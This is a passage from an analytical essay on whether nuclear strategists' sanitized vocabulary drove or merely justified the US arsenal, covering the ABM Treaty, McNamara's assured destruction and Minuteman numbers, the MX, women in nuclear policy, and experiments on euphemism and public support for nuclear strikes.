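Emanuel Adler makes the fullest case that the experts' ideas helped the superpowers cooperate. He calls the American arms controllers an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. No one had experienced a war between two nuclear-armed sides, so leaders depended on theories and models to decide what to expect. Adler argues that the arms controllers worked out a theory, the US government chose it as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union and ended up in the ABM Treaty.

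These ideas did not spread easily at first. Analysts at RAND noted in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners seemed to have no interest in the technical approach. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes how American scientists told their Soviet counterparts in 1964 that missile defences would not stop a determined enemy and would set off a race between offence and defence. The Americans proposed a treaty. That November the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a new missile defence system through Moscow. A Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965, and other private meetings gave the two sides more chances to argue. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted strict limits on missile defences.

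Adler lists several reasons, besides the influence of American ideas, why Soviet leaders wanted an agreement. They thought the Americans were well ahead in technology, and they wanted recognition as equals, better relations with the West, and more money for the civilian economy. A government with all those reasons might have signed whatever it thought of stability theory, so the agreement does not show that the Americans had taught the Soviet side to see the problem correctly. The shared vocabulary probably mattered most in helping the negotiators identify which weapons to limit. Two governments that both want to save money can still fail to agree if one regards a missile defence as a shield and the other regards it as preparation for an attack.

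Adler's argument is awkward for both sides of the debate about language. If the theory only justified decisions that officials had made for other reasons, we can't credit it with the ABM Treaty or blame it much for the arsenals. If it changed what leaders expected and wanted, it could have done both good and harm. Critics who think the language influenced decisions to build missiles but not decisions to limit them need further evidence for that difference, and so do defenders who think the opposite.

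The restraint lasted thirty years. After North Korea tested a missile and worries grew about Iran and Iraq, the Clinton administration tried and failed to amend the treaty, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. President George W. Bush then withdrew from it to build a limited defence. The old argument about Soviet retaliation barely applied to an enemy that had only a handful of missiles and that American officials were not sure they could deter.

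### Learning the language to change policy

Someone who agrees with Cohn about the language may still decide to learn it, because the people who make policy speak it. Larkin had more warning than most when she learned it. She first read Cohn at Wellesley, a women's college, where her professor had begun the course by telling students that much of the vocabulary was euphemisms for killing people. Her later impatience with outsiders suggests that the warning did not fully protect her. She came to see the language as a game in which "everything is made up and the points don't matter".

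But Larkin also partly defends abstract language. Every field has its own vocabulary, she says, and the vast majority of people who work on nuclear weapons want to reduce the danger. She thinks some compartmentalization is probably necessary for people who have to think about nuclear war every day. She has also become more sympathetic to policymakers, whom she sees as ordinary people dealing with an extraordinary technology. That sympathy could be another sign that the language has changed her, or it could come from knowing more about the job. We can't tell which from her essay, but she still asks what a "limited" war would actually look like, so she has kept at least one of the questions that Cohn feared people would lose.

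The think tank New America collected a larger set of cases in *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (Hurlburt, Weingarten and colleagues, 2019), based on interviews with 23 women who had worked on nuclear weapons, arms control and non-proliferation since the 1970s, under Republican and Democratic presidents. Women made up 12 per cent of the people who held leadership positions in the field between the 1970s and 2019, according to *What Four Decades of Women Working in Nuclear Policy Found*, published by Ms. magazine.

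The interviewees described arms control and non-proliferation as fairly open to women and new ideas, but said a small "priesthood" controlled deterrence policy and used abstract logic and jargon to keep newcomers out. Michèle Flournoy, who became under secretary of defense for policy, said she had to master the technical details and then "the orthodoxy", including Kahn and Schelling, before she was allowed an opinion. She called the resulting pressure to think along accepted lines a "consensual straitjacket". A mentor told Elaine Bunn, later a senior Pentagon official on nuclear policy, that nobody would take her seriously unless she worked on targeting as well as arms control.

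This supports Cohn's account of what happened when she tried plain English, and it comes from people who spent their whole careers in the field. It gives less support to her claim that learning the language transforms the speaker. One Pentagon official told the interviewers that she found it draining to think all day about how to use nuclear weapons, because she saw her job as preventing their use. She had evidently learned the vocabulary well enough to work on a review of nuclear policy, but the work still troubled her. However, women who had lost their misgivings might not have mentioned them, and those who could not bear the work had probably left.

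It is also hard to tell how often fluent insiders changed policy. When Hurlburt and colleagues asked for an example, several interviewees chose the destruction of Syria's declared chemical weapons, which was carried out aboard a ship in 2014. Pentagon colleagues had dismissed the idea as too unusual, but a small group of well-placed women kept pushing until the government adopted it. They succeeded because they were senior and stubborn. The weapons were also chemical and belonged to another country, so nobody had to question deterrence. Stronger evidence would be an insider who used a mastery of stability theory to get rid of an American nuclear weapon that other nuclear strategists wanted to keep.

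### Objections from feminists and political scientists

Several of the women in the New America study disliked the idea that women are naturally more peaceful than men. One said it irritated her "to no end", partly because it made it harder for men on the military side to take women seriously. Another said "we don't soften policy by adding estrogen". Cohn does not believe women are naturally more peaceful either, but campaigners have often linked women with peace. This can backfire by letting officials treat concern for the victims as a womanly feeling, as Cohn thought Nikki Haley did.

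Flournoy said that women are "socialized" to question basic assumptions and that the nuclear field did not welcome this. Her explanation is based on upbringing instead of nature, but it is still a generalization about women, and the study had no male interviewees for comparison. Men who disliked the orthodoxy may have felt just as constrained.

Political scientists have raised the question of evidence more broadly. Nicholls (2016), in *Feminism and IR and the Conditions for Critical Dialogue*, discusses the best-known exchange. In "You Just Don't Understand" (1997), J. Ann Tickner tried to explain why feminists and conventional scholars of international relations kept talking past each other. Robert Keohane, one of the most influential conventional scholars, replied the next year and urged feminists to state their claims in a form that evidence could count against. He had earlier acknowledged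 that feminist perspectives contained "valid insights", though they were not necessarily superior to traditional views, in a passage Zalewski quotes in *Feminist Standpoint Theory Meets International Relations Theory*.

Cohn's claim about gender could meet Keohane's demand fairly easily. A researcher could have groups of analysts compare two war plans and arrange for one member of each group to object to the number of deaths. The objector would be a man in some groups and a woman in others, and would speak calmly in some and with distress in others. If gender coding silences people, the groups should dismiss the distressed objection more often, and a man who makes it should lose standing for sounding unmanly. If they dismiss the calm objection just as often, they may simply think deaths are outside the task.

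Tickner's side can reply, without rejecting evidence, that an experiment on analysts would not explain how their field came to treat some questions as technical and others as sentimental, which is a question for historians. Eschle and Maiguashca (2009) describe a mainstream that seeks objective, scientific knowledge and struggles to relate to openly political research. In an interview with E-International Relations, Tickner says that knowledge gains "tremendous power" when people label it scientific, and that the winners usually get to tell the story.

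The strategists also do poorly by Keohane's standard. They predicted that secure second-strike forces would prevent a nuclear war, and none has occurred, but luck could explain that record even if their theory were wrong. Egeland and colleagues note that the latest edition of the standard history of nuclear strategy attributes the survival of several Cold War close calls as much to good luck as to good management. The strategists could not test their conclusions by rerunning the Cold War with different missiles, yet officials treated those conclusions as expertise for most of the period.

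## Did the vocabulary drive the nuclear buildup or only justify it?

American officials listened to the strategists for decades, but that does not show that what they heard changed which weapons they built. Cohn suspected that the strategists' language mostly served to justify decisions officials had made for other reasons. Anyone who credits the same language with the limits on missile defence must believe that it influenced policy.

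If the concepts drove decisions, the number of weapons should change when the concept changes, and the records should show officials working out a requirement before arriving at a number. If the concepts only justified decisions, the number should come first and stay roughly the same while the reasons for it change. Neither test is conclusive, because an official may choose a number for a sound strategic reason and only write the reason down later. Also, a reason invented to defend a number can limit what the government does afterwards, because opponents can quote it.

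The view that the vocabulary only justified the buildup fits the initial decision to acquire the bomb well. Egeland and colleagues point to a finding in Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels's standard history of nuclear strategy that governments have typically decided to build nuclear weapons before they had a coherent strategy for using them. It is less clear whether the vocabulary only justified decisions once strategists were working inside the government and had to say how many missiles were enough.

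### Assured destruction and the thousand missiles

Robert McNamara proposed in a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962 to fight a nuclear war somewhat like a conventional one, by attacking Soviet forces and sparing cities at first. This policy had no natural limit, since every new Soviet missile was a new target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Strategic Air Command's leaders responded by asking for some 10,000 Minutemen, the main American land-based missile. McNamara kept asking his adviser William Kaufmann what the ceiling was.

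Under "assured destruction", American forces had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy a fixed share of the Soviet population and industry. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) gives the shares as 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two thirds of industry at first, and later 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

The argument for stopping there was that each extra warhead would add less damage. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, published the calculation in 1971, and the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarises it. They measured the force in one-megaton equivalents, a unit that lets planners add up weapons of different sizes. They estimated that 100 of these reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent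 of industry. Another 100 would kill about 15 million more people, raising the totals to 21 per cent of the population and 72 per cent of industry.

So 200 delivered equivalents would satisfy the later version of the rule, but McNamara's staff planned for the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines to be able to deliver 400 megatons each, in total six times what the rule required. They could defend this as insurance in case two of the three failed, but then most of the force was insurance, and the rule did not set how much insurance to have.

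In October 1963 a White House official, Carl Kaysen, compared McNamara's arguments for the missile force with the number of missiles planned. His top-secret note of 25 October to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, has been published by the Office of the Historian and reviews three years of McNamara's proposals. In 1961 McNamara had justified the force as a way to attack Soviet forces under careful control. In 1962 he emphasised limiting the damage to the United States if deterrence failed, and in 1963 he emphasised assured destruction. The planned total of American ballistic missiles went from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972, while the estimated number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750.

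Kaysen thought the numbers might just be the fewest missiles McNamara believed the armed services would accept. He also predicted that Enthoven would respond to his criticism by changing the rationale but not the numbers.

This seems to be roughly what happened. In his draft of August 1963, McNamara asked for 1,200 Minutemen instead of 950. In Kaysen's summary, the draft required the force to destroy "a sufficient fraction" of Soviet people and industry, and Kaysen asked how much was enough. By 13 November McNamara had specified in his memorandum 30 per cent of the population (about 68 million people) and half of industry, and he still asked for 1,200 missiles. The table gives the estimated Soviet losses in both versions if many things went badly for the United States.

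| Minutemen | August: population, industry | November: population, industry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17%, 30% | 17%, 30% |
| 950 | 25%, 45% | 29%, 50% |
| 1,000 | not given | 30%, 51% |
| 1,200 | 30%, 51% | 32%, 53% |
| 1,400 | 33%, 55% | 33%, 54% |

The November thresholds almost exactly match what 1,200 missiles achieved in the August calculation. If McNamara's staff already had those thresholds in mind in August, the concept determined the size of the force. If they added them after Kaysen asked his question, they probably took them from the row for the force they already wanted. The second explanation looks more likely, because the planned force had been about the same size for two years under other justifications. But this is an inference from two sets of figures, and the drafts and working papers from those ten weeks could overturn it. A historian would need to check when "30 per cent"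 first appears in those papers, and whether anyone had by then calculated what 1,200 missiles would do.

Once McNamara had stated a threshold, other officials could use it against him. Kermit Gordon, the budget director, noticed that 950 missiles now nearly met it. In Gordon (1963), *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, he added that under expected conditions the United States could meet it without any Minutemen, because its other forces would kill 115 million people, half the Soviet population. He recommended a slower buildup that would cut the next year's new spending authority by $571 million. He listed three arguments against his own proposal. Only one, the uncertainty of the estimates, was strategic. The others were that the chiefs of the services other than the Air Force had already agreed to McNamara's figures, and that Congress and the public might not accept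 the first budget without a further strategic buildup.

The case for more than 950 missiles depended heavily on the pessimistic assumptions. Kaysen pointed out that six separate things had to go wrong together, and even if each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all six was one in 64. He then dropped the matter, partly because the immediate saving was small and partly because he did not want to give supporters of Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican senator, an issue to attack. Although Kaysen was arguing for restraint, he calculated casualties as coldly as anyone else. He estimated that 250 extra missiles would limit damage enough to reduce American casualties by 3.5 million, and he called that benefit "fairly small".

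The buildup stopped at 1,000 Minutemen. On the November figures, this was exactly enough to meet both thresholds, which is the best evidence that the rule set the size of the force. But Bundy wrote, in a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, that McNamara chose a number Congress would find acceptably large and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. The later history favours Bundy's account, because the number of missiles did not fall when the required share of the population fell to between 20 and 25 per cent.

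Even if the rule did not determine the number of missiles, it may have kept it down. Bundy said that the politically important alternatives were the Air Force's, which ran from 2,400 missiles to 10,000. In 1996 Kaufmann called assured destruction "a device to try to fend off the Air Force" and "a white lie". It was useful for that purpose because anyone could use it to show that several thousand more missiles would add very little, although it did not establish that 1,000 was the right number. But McNamara was already resisting the services before he adopted the rule, so he might have found another argument without it. LeMay (1961), *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, records General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force objecting to cuts well below what the services had recommended.

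The rule also did not describe what the weapons were for. Only 18 per cent of them were aimed at cities and industry, according to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In another article, General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, told the magazine that planners "never targeted cities", but that can't be entirely right, since the command's own 1956 target study listed population. McNamara could defend the size of the force by the damage it would do to Soviet cities, even though the officers who would fire it aimed most of the weapons at other targets.

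Some testimony suggests that analysis did shape policy. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Air Force officer and analyst Kent credits an analytical insight with moving policy from limiting damage towards secure retaliation. Payne (2012) writes that a generation of officials learned the assured destruction formula, and that it still affected official assessments of requirements well into the 1980s. But analysts may be inclined to remember analysis as decisive, and a formula can stay in official assessments without determining policy. Stronger evidence of its influence would be a year in which the formula called for fewer weapons than the services and Congress wanted, and the government built fewer.

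The 1970s were not such a period. The number of land-based missiles stayed almost flat, but the number of warheads on them grew. According to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), American land-based missiles by then carried about 2,150 warheads and submarine missiles about 5,000. Many were much smaller than a megaton, but it is still hard to explain a force of that size by a requirement of 200 delivered equivalent megatons alone.

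### Fire damage and the number of weapons

Technostrategic language also includes the methods planners use to work out what a weapon does, and there is better evidence in this case that a habit of thought affected what planners believed they needed. Lynn Eden found that American planners counted blast damage but left out fire damage.

A 300-kiloton warhead would set fire to roughly 45 to 60 square miles, according to Atomic Archive's review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*. The air in that area would be hotter than boiling water, and winds would reach hurricane force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners count only the blast, which destroys everything within two miles, while the fire would destroy everything within four. Area grows with the square of the distance, so they are counting only a quarter of the area the warhead would destroy. To cover a large industrial city, they would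 order four warheads where one would be enough.

The error would be much smaller for some targets. Fire does little to a missile in a concrete silo, and a lone radar station needs one warhead whether or not the planner counts fire damage. The overcount would have been largest for factories, headquarters and bases in or near cities. Frankel, in a chapter for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, says only that assessments which included fire and other neglected effects "might support lower arsenal levels".

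The summary of Eden (2004), *City on Fire*, makes the bolder claim that by ignoring fire, planners "were able to demand" far more weapons than they needed. Taken alone, that sounds like the view that the vocabulary only justified the buildup, with officers choosing a method because it produced a large number. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read Eden's book in much this way, and in Physics Today's *Whole World on Fire* he accused her of having no explanation except conspiracy. Eden replied in *Book review on fire* that she had argued vigorously against explaining the omission by the organisation's interests. She traced it instead to habits that planners had formed before the Second World War, when they concentrated on precision bombing. An analyst who had spent decades studying blast broadly agreed, writing in a Physics Today letter printed under the same title that the first plans for using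 atomic bombs might have been different if fire had received as much effort as blast.

If Eden is right, the planners were sincere and their method misled them, which is closer to "drove" than to "justified". It is less clear that the mistake enlarged the arsenal. Another letter in Physics Today repeats a remark from her book by Vice Admiral Michael Colley, who said "fire is gravy" and that the attack was already devastating without it. A planner who thinks this way will not order fewer warheads because someone has calculated the fire damage. Harold Brode and other physicists eventually developed a model of that damage, and planners came close to adopting it in the early 1990s but did not, according to the summary of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*.

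The Minuteman decision is another reason for doubt. Counting fire would have raised the estimated deaths from each warhead, so McNamara's rule would have required fewer missiles. But Gordon had already told the president that, under expected conditions, the rule required none, so a higher estimate of deaths would probably not have changed the total much. The omission is more likely to have mattered at lower levels, where staff officers matched warheads to long lists of targets and reported how many more they needed. Declassifying their requirement studies and rerunning the calculations with fire included would show how many of the warheads they requested resulted from the omission.

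### The MX and the "window of vulnerability"

By the late 1970s many American experts feared that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to destroy American missiles in their silos. They called the dangerous period ahead the "window of vulnerability". By 1983 the Soviet Union had more than 5,000 warheads on land-based missiles, and aiming two at each of the 1,047 American silos would use only 2,094.

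The MX was meant to solve this problem. Zwart (2012) describes an original plan for 200 missiles that could destroy hardened targets quickly and would be based so that they could survive an attack. U.S. senators were told at a hearing on the 1981 budget that the president had ordered full development because the existing missiles were increasingly vulnerable, and that the basing might cost $20 billion. No basing plan lasted. In November 1982 President Reagan proposed packing the missiles close together in new silos, and within weeks he had to appoint a commission under Brent Scowcroft to look for an alternative.

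In April 1983 the commission recommended putting MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, even though the vulnerability of those silos had been the main argument for a new missile. Reagan endorsed the recommendation on 19 April and asked for 100 missiles, according to the Office of the Historian.

The commission answered the obvious objection by saying that people had been wrong to consider the silos in isolation from the bombers. If the Soviet Union timed its warheads to hit the silos and the bomber bases together, most of the bombers on alert would take off when it launched the first long-range missiles. If it fired everything at once, missiles from nearby submarines would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before anything reached the silos, and the United States could use that time to launch its own missiles. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally to the missiles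 already in the silos. If it was right, much of the urgency about the window had been misplaced.

So the commission needed other reasons for the MX. It said the United States had to be able to threaten hardened Soviet targets, correct a perceived imbalance and give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. The plan still fit poorly with the commission's own theory of stability, because a hundred missiles with ten warheads each put 1,000 warheads where an attacker could destroy them with about 200 of its own. The commission recommended developing a small single-warhead missile because it would not offer an attacker that advantage. An article published by the Belfer Center (1983) called the findings "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more".

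Of these cases, the MX fits the gloss view best, because the missile outlasted the main reason for building it. A defender can fairly say that one of the original reasons survived, since the ability to destroy hardened targets had been part of the plan from the start. The programme also shrank from 200 missiles to 50, which Zwart attributes to rivalry between the services, competition for money, arms control, relations with Moscow and opposition in Congress. The vulnerability of the silos helped those opponents. It also bothered some supporters, and the Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* complained that the commission had not taken survivability seriously enough. The theory may have done more to reduce the number of MX missiles than to get them built. The commission's private papers could help, especially if they show whether its members had settled on keeping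 the MX, and sounded out Congress, before they agreed on the reasons.

### Defending what other people believe

Steven Kull, a psychotherapist, asked defence experts why they wanted such weapons. According to a 1989 review of his book *Minds at War* in The New York Review of Books, he interviewed 81 men and three women known for supporting a strong defence, including former secretaries of defense and members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Most admitted, at least some of the time, that the Soviet Union was amply deterred whatever the exact balance of weapons. Many still wanted to match particular Soviet systems because they thought allies, voters or third-world governments cared about the balance. One former member of the Joint Chiefs said he was not really worried about the military side of the balance, but that third-world governments "just count" the weapons.

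Another man told Kull that the United States had to look ready to win a nuclear war because the Soviet Union believed it could win one. He himself thought the idea senseless. Kull asked how he knew that Soviet leaders were not also pretending. The man laughed in surprise and said he didn't know, and that if they were, both sides were wasting money.

Kull chose to interview people whose views he thought unrealistic and then argued with them, so some may have conceded more than they believed. But the Scowcroft commission had used the argument from perceptions in public to defend the MX, so Kull did not coax that argument out of the people he interviewed.

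Kull's interviews count against both of the simple views. The experts who doubted the theory can't have wanted the weapons because it had convinced them. But if they meant what they told Kull, the theory was still part of their reason, since they wanted the weapons to satisfy people who supposedly believed it. A theory can increase the demand for missiles even if nobody believes it, as long as each expert thinks the others do. However, "other people believe it" is also a convenient thing to say if the real reason is wanting a bigger budget. Letters or minutes showing that officials checked what the allies actually thought, and changed their plans when they found out, would be good evidence that the experts were sincere.

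The reviewer adds that by announcing dangerous imbalances to get money from Congress, the experts had helped create the perceptions they worried about. He also says the Scowcroft commission closed the window of vulnerability just by declaring that it had never been open. This overstates what the commission wrote, since it thought the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all the silos. But most people did become less alarmed while the silos remained about as exposed as before, which is hard to explain if the arithmetic had been the main cause of their alarm.

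### The historians' quarrel

The historian Bruce Kuklick generalised from cases like these in *Blind Oracles* (2006), a study of American intellectuals and foreign policy from George Kennan to Henry Kissinger. He concluded that most of the strategists had little influence, and at best supplied a rationale for policies that leaders had adopted for political reasons. Kaysen's note fits this conclusion well. The Cato Institute (2013), which wanted a much smaller arsenal, went further and said that nuclear policies had long rested on "myths invented to manage Pentagon politics", placate allies and to some extent bluff enemies. Kaufmann's white lie was invented in this sense, but the planners who left out fire were not inventing a myth if Eden is right that they made an honest mistake.

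Egeland, Fraise and Taha made a related complaint in 2021 about *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, the standard history, which Freedman first published in 1981 and rewrote with Michaels for the fourth edition of 2019. They thought Freedman and Michaels explained very well what the strategists wrote but seldom asked what the strategists were trying to achieve or who had paid for the work. Pierre Gallois, who argued that France needed its own bomb, was marketing director of Dassault, the main contractor for the first French nuclear bombers. Wohlstetter, who defended the American guarantee to Europe against Gallois's arguments, worked at RAND, which got most of its money from the Pentagon. Two of Herman Kahn's best-known books received funding from Martin-Marietta, then the leading maker of American intercontinental missiles.

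Without accusing these men of lying, Egeland and colleagues argue that rich patrons help decide whose sincere opinions get published and read, so the result is less a marketplace of ideas than "a marketplace of justifications". They also object that Freedman and Michaels treat the need for a retaliatory force as something the early strategists discovered, rather than a hypothesis they put forward in a political argument, and note that the book does not mention Cohn.

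Knowing who paid for the work reveals something about motive but little about influence. Wohlstetter's most famous argument, that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack, was unflattering to the Air Force, although the Air Force could also use it to ask for more resources. Stronger evidence that patrons shaped the debate would be a funder's correspondence about which manuscripts to support, or good work that went unpublished because nobody would pay for it.

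Freedman and Michaels's own history supports part of the complaint, since it finds that governments usually chose the bomb before they had a strategy for it. Egeland and colleagues consider this finding a fundamental challenge to the field, and Kuklick concluded something similar. But it helps the critics less than it seems to. If Gallois's theory did little to bring about the French bomb, his job at Dassault may explain why the theory became famous, but not why France has the bomb. The critics also need the theories to have had some effect, because otherwise it would hardly matter who paid for them. In the Minuteman case, the theory had a modest effect. The number of missiles was probably chosen before the rationale, but once McNamara had written the rationale down, his own government's budget director used it to ask for fewer missiles.

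## Do sanitized words change people's judgments?

Budget memoranda and missile counts show what officials did with the strategists' reasons, but they can't separate a word's effect from that of the facts and interests that came with it. Psychologists can isolate the effect of wording by describing the same act in different words to two randomly assigned groups. If the groups' judgments differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

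### Softer names for the same act

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) had 1,906 people in the United States evaluate actions described with either a harsh term, such as "torture", or a milder one, such as "enhanced interrogation". People judged the actions more favourably when they read the milder term.

*The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023) reports eight experiments of this kind with 4,828 people. The effect shrank but did not disappear when participants learned more about what had happened. This makes sense if readers treat the word partly as evidence. Someone who knows only that officials call an interrogation "enhanced" may reasonably picture something fairly mild, and will rely less on the word after reading what the interrogators did. Participants also thought both the harsh and the mild descriptions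 were largely truthful, so speakers can use the milder word to sway people without seeming dishonest.

Walker's result suggests that euphemisms should affect nuclear analysts less than the public, because analysts know far more about what a warhead does. But it doesn't show which kind of knowledge makes people less susceptible, and an analyst can know the blast pressure at every distance from an explosion while knowing little about what happens to the people there.

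Other researchers have found the same effect with other acts. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports a series of studies with 3,081 people, in which softer labels for bribery and fraud made the acts seem less serious and people less inclined to punish them. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (2026), Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues report that the effect persisted even after participants read an accurate description.

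Gorodnicheva and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment, in which 38 people read 40 very short stories, each in a blunt, a euphemistic and a harmless version, and rated how serious the violation was from 0 to 5. The average ratings were 4.09 for the blunt versions, 3.61 for the euphemistic ones and 0.74 for the harmless ones, so the euphemisms closed about a seventh of the gap between blunt and harmless. Some of that effect may come from differences in meaning rather than tone. One pair of words was "lie" and "conceal", and a blood donor who conceals his HIV status has not necessarily lied about it. Participants also saw every version of every story, which may have made the wording affect their ratings more than it would in ordinary reading.

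In Walker's dissertation, American partisans also thought speakers who used their own side's terms, such as "expand voting rights", were more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the same change neutrally. They distrusted speakers who used the other side's terms. If strategists react the same way, Cohn's failed attempt to use plain English with them would have made them trust her less, whatever she asked. This fits Musgrave's explanation at least as well as Cohn's, because people have a reason to learn a vocabulary that earns trust even if it doesn't change how they think.

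### A hundred thousand deaths or two million

Much of the language Cohn heard consisted of numbers, and people's feelings about deaths don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others call this psychic numbing, using the term more narrowly than Lifton did.

Surveys about nuclear war provide some of the evidence. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and were much more willing to use them when they would destroy an important target more effectively than conventional weapons. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, described a hypothetical war with Iran that resembled 1945, in which the United States could fight on and lose 20,000 troops or end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. About 56 per cent approved of a strike that would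 kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent still approved of one that would kill 2 million, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025).

Slovic and colleagues, including Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, extended the experiment in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). They surveyed 2,957 American adults online in 2024 and varied the number of troops at risk. About one in seven respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the article they read gave no figure for troop losses. With 40,000 troops at risk, half preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36 per cent preferred one that would kill 2 million. Across the different levels of troop losses, the larger civilian death toll reduced support from 31.6 to 27.6 per cent.

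This is weaker evidence of numbing than it looks. About 70 per cent of all choices were for the ground war, and many people who chose it said that killing civilians was wrong or that nobody should use nuclear weapons. Someone who would refuse on principle to kill 100,000 civilians would also refuse to kill 2 million, so his answer stays the same even though he may feel the difference keenly.

In the second half of the experiment, Slovic and colleagues told everyone that the military now had two possible targets, one where a bomb would kill 100,000 people and one where it would kill 2 million, and asked them to choose again.

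| Strike offered at first | Support for that strike | Support for either strike when both were offered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Very few people chose the deadlier strike once they could compare it with the smaller one. In the group that had first seen only the deadlier strike, support for it fell from 27.6 to 5.1 per cent. But support for using some nuclear weapon rose by more than 12 percentage points, and 169 people who had first preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike. One respondent found the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain" but hated thinking this way.

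A person can consistently accept 100,000 deaths and reject 2 million, so some of that rise is reasonable and the bottom row alone can't show a bias. The two figures in the last column are a better comparison, because both groups now had the same three options and differed only in which strike they had seen first. The gap of almost eight points is a reasonable estimate of how much more acceptable 100,000 deaths became to people who had first considered 2 million.

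This can happen without euphemism. It is close to what happened among the strategists who started from 36 million deaths and were pleased with 30 million, and it supports Cohn's worry that experts end up choosing between good nuclear weapons and bad ones.

Leaving an option out can have a similar effect. According to Scientific American, Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, found that more people declined to launch when she listed "don't launch" among the options than when she listed only strikes with different death tolls. Evidently, some people who picked the least deadly strike wanted no strike at all but did not think to say so.

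Personal attitudes mattered more than any of these changes in presentation. Slovic and colleagues asked respondents about eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held one or none.

### Women, men and the troops

Women are more dovish than men in almost all polls, but not in these surveys. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that the Iran study found no significant difference between the sexes. He guessed that women usually oppose war in order to protect people they love, and that protecting American soldiers outweighed their other views here.

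The later surveys fit that guess fairly well. Women were more likely than men to support the nuclear strike in all ten surveys that put the expected American losses at between 100 and 40,000. Slovic and colleagues then ran two more surveys that left out troop deaths and said instead that continuing the war would cause political tension and public opposition. In these, men were more supportive, especially of the strike that would kill 2 million people. The difference between the sexes reversed, but the new surveys had changed the facts of the story as well as the wording.

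These results count against the idea that women are naturally more peaceful. They provide little evidence for or against Cohn's own claim about gender, because the respondents answered online, without colleagues who could react with silence if they mentioned the dead.

### Plain words, jargon and "race"

Slovic and colleagues told every respondent how many "Iranian civilian deaths" to expect, and close to 30 per cent still chose to launch. This is evidence against the hope that plain speech would make nuclear war unthinkable.

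Plain speech may need more detail than a number to change people's judgments. Americans who received vivid information from Koch and Wells about what nuclear and conventional weapons do to a city were less likely to support a nuclear attack, according to the anti-war group World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*. In Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?*, the researchers recall that General Leslie Groves told a Senate committee in 1945 that radiation exposure was a pleasant way to die, and they conclude that he was right to worry about how much Americans knew. Of these experiments, this one is closest to Cohn's contrast between a survivor's description and a general's. But the vivid version added facts as well as changing the words, so the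 experiment can't isolate the effect of the words.

Goddard and Larkin (2025) point out in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that Carpenter and Montgomery reran one of the survey experiments with variations that included moral framing, and found that norms against targeting civilians did restrain the public. Their main objection, though, is that the surveys treat a norm as a fixed rule that a person either follows or ignores, when in politics people argue about what the rule requires. An official who wants to use a small, accurate nuclear weapon can say that it spares civilians, and so use the norm against killing civilians to justify it. A survey that fixes the description of the weapon in advance leaves that argument out.

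A direct test of jargon would give two groups the same definition of the target and the same estimate of deaths, but call the attack a "countervalue strike" for one group and "an attack on cities" for the other.

Researchers can run such comparisons cheaply on language models, though these test the models' judgments rather than people's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 invented crises and asked what a nuclear-armed state should do. Each crisis came in three versions. One had no extra text. The other two added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned either a "strategic" or a "tactical" nuclear strike as a possible response. Compared with no extra text, the strategic version changed how often the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use by between −1.3 and +8.3 percentage points, and the increase was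 statistically significant for three models. Only two models gave significantly different answers to the strategic and tactical versions.

The added sentences introduced new facts, and a threat to a state's survival is a good reason to act differently. The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Changing the state being advised from the United States to North Korea raised the share of nuclear answers from 10 to 31 per cent, a far bigger change than any added sentence produced.

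The euphemism results don't apply to the claim that calling AI development a "race" makes people want to speed it up. "Race" is a metaphor, and "arms race" sounds worse than "competition". A reader who sees the phrase may conclude that their country has to hurry, or that governments should negotiate. An experimenter could give several groups the same account of what American and Chinese AI companies are doing and change only the label, with one group seeing no label. The questions should ask separately about faster development and about an agreement to slow down, because some people will want both. If only one version of the account says that the rival is ahead, the experiment will have the same flaw as the crises written for the language models.

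### A reading and a training

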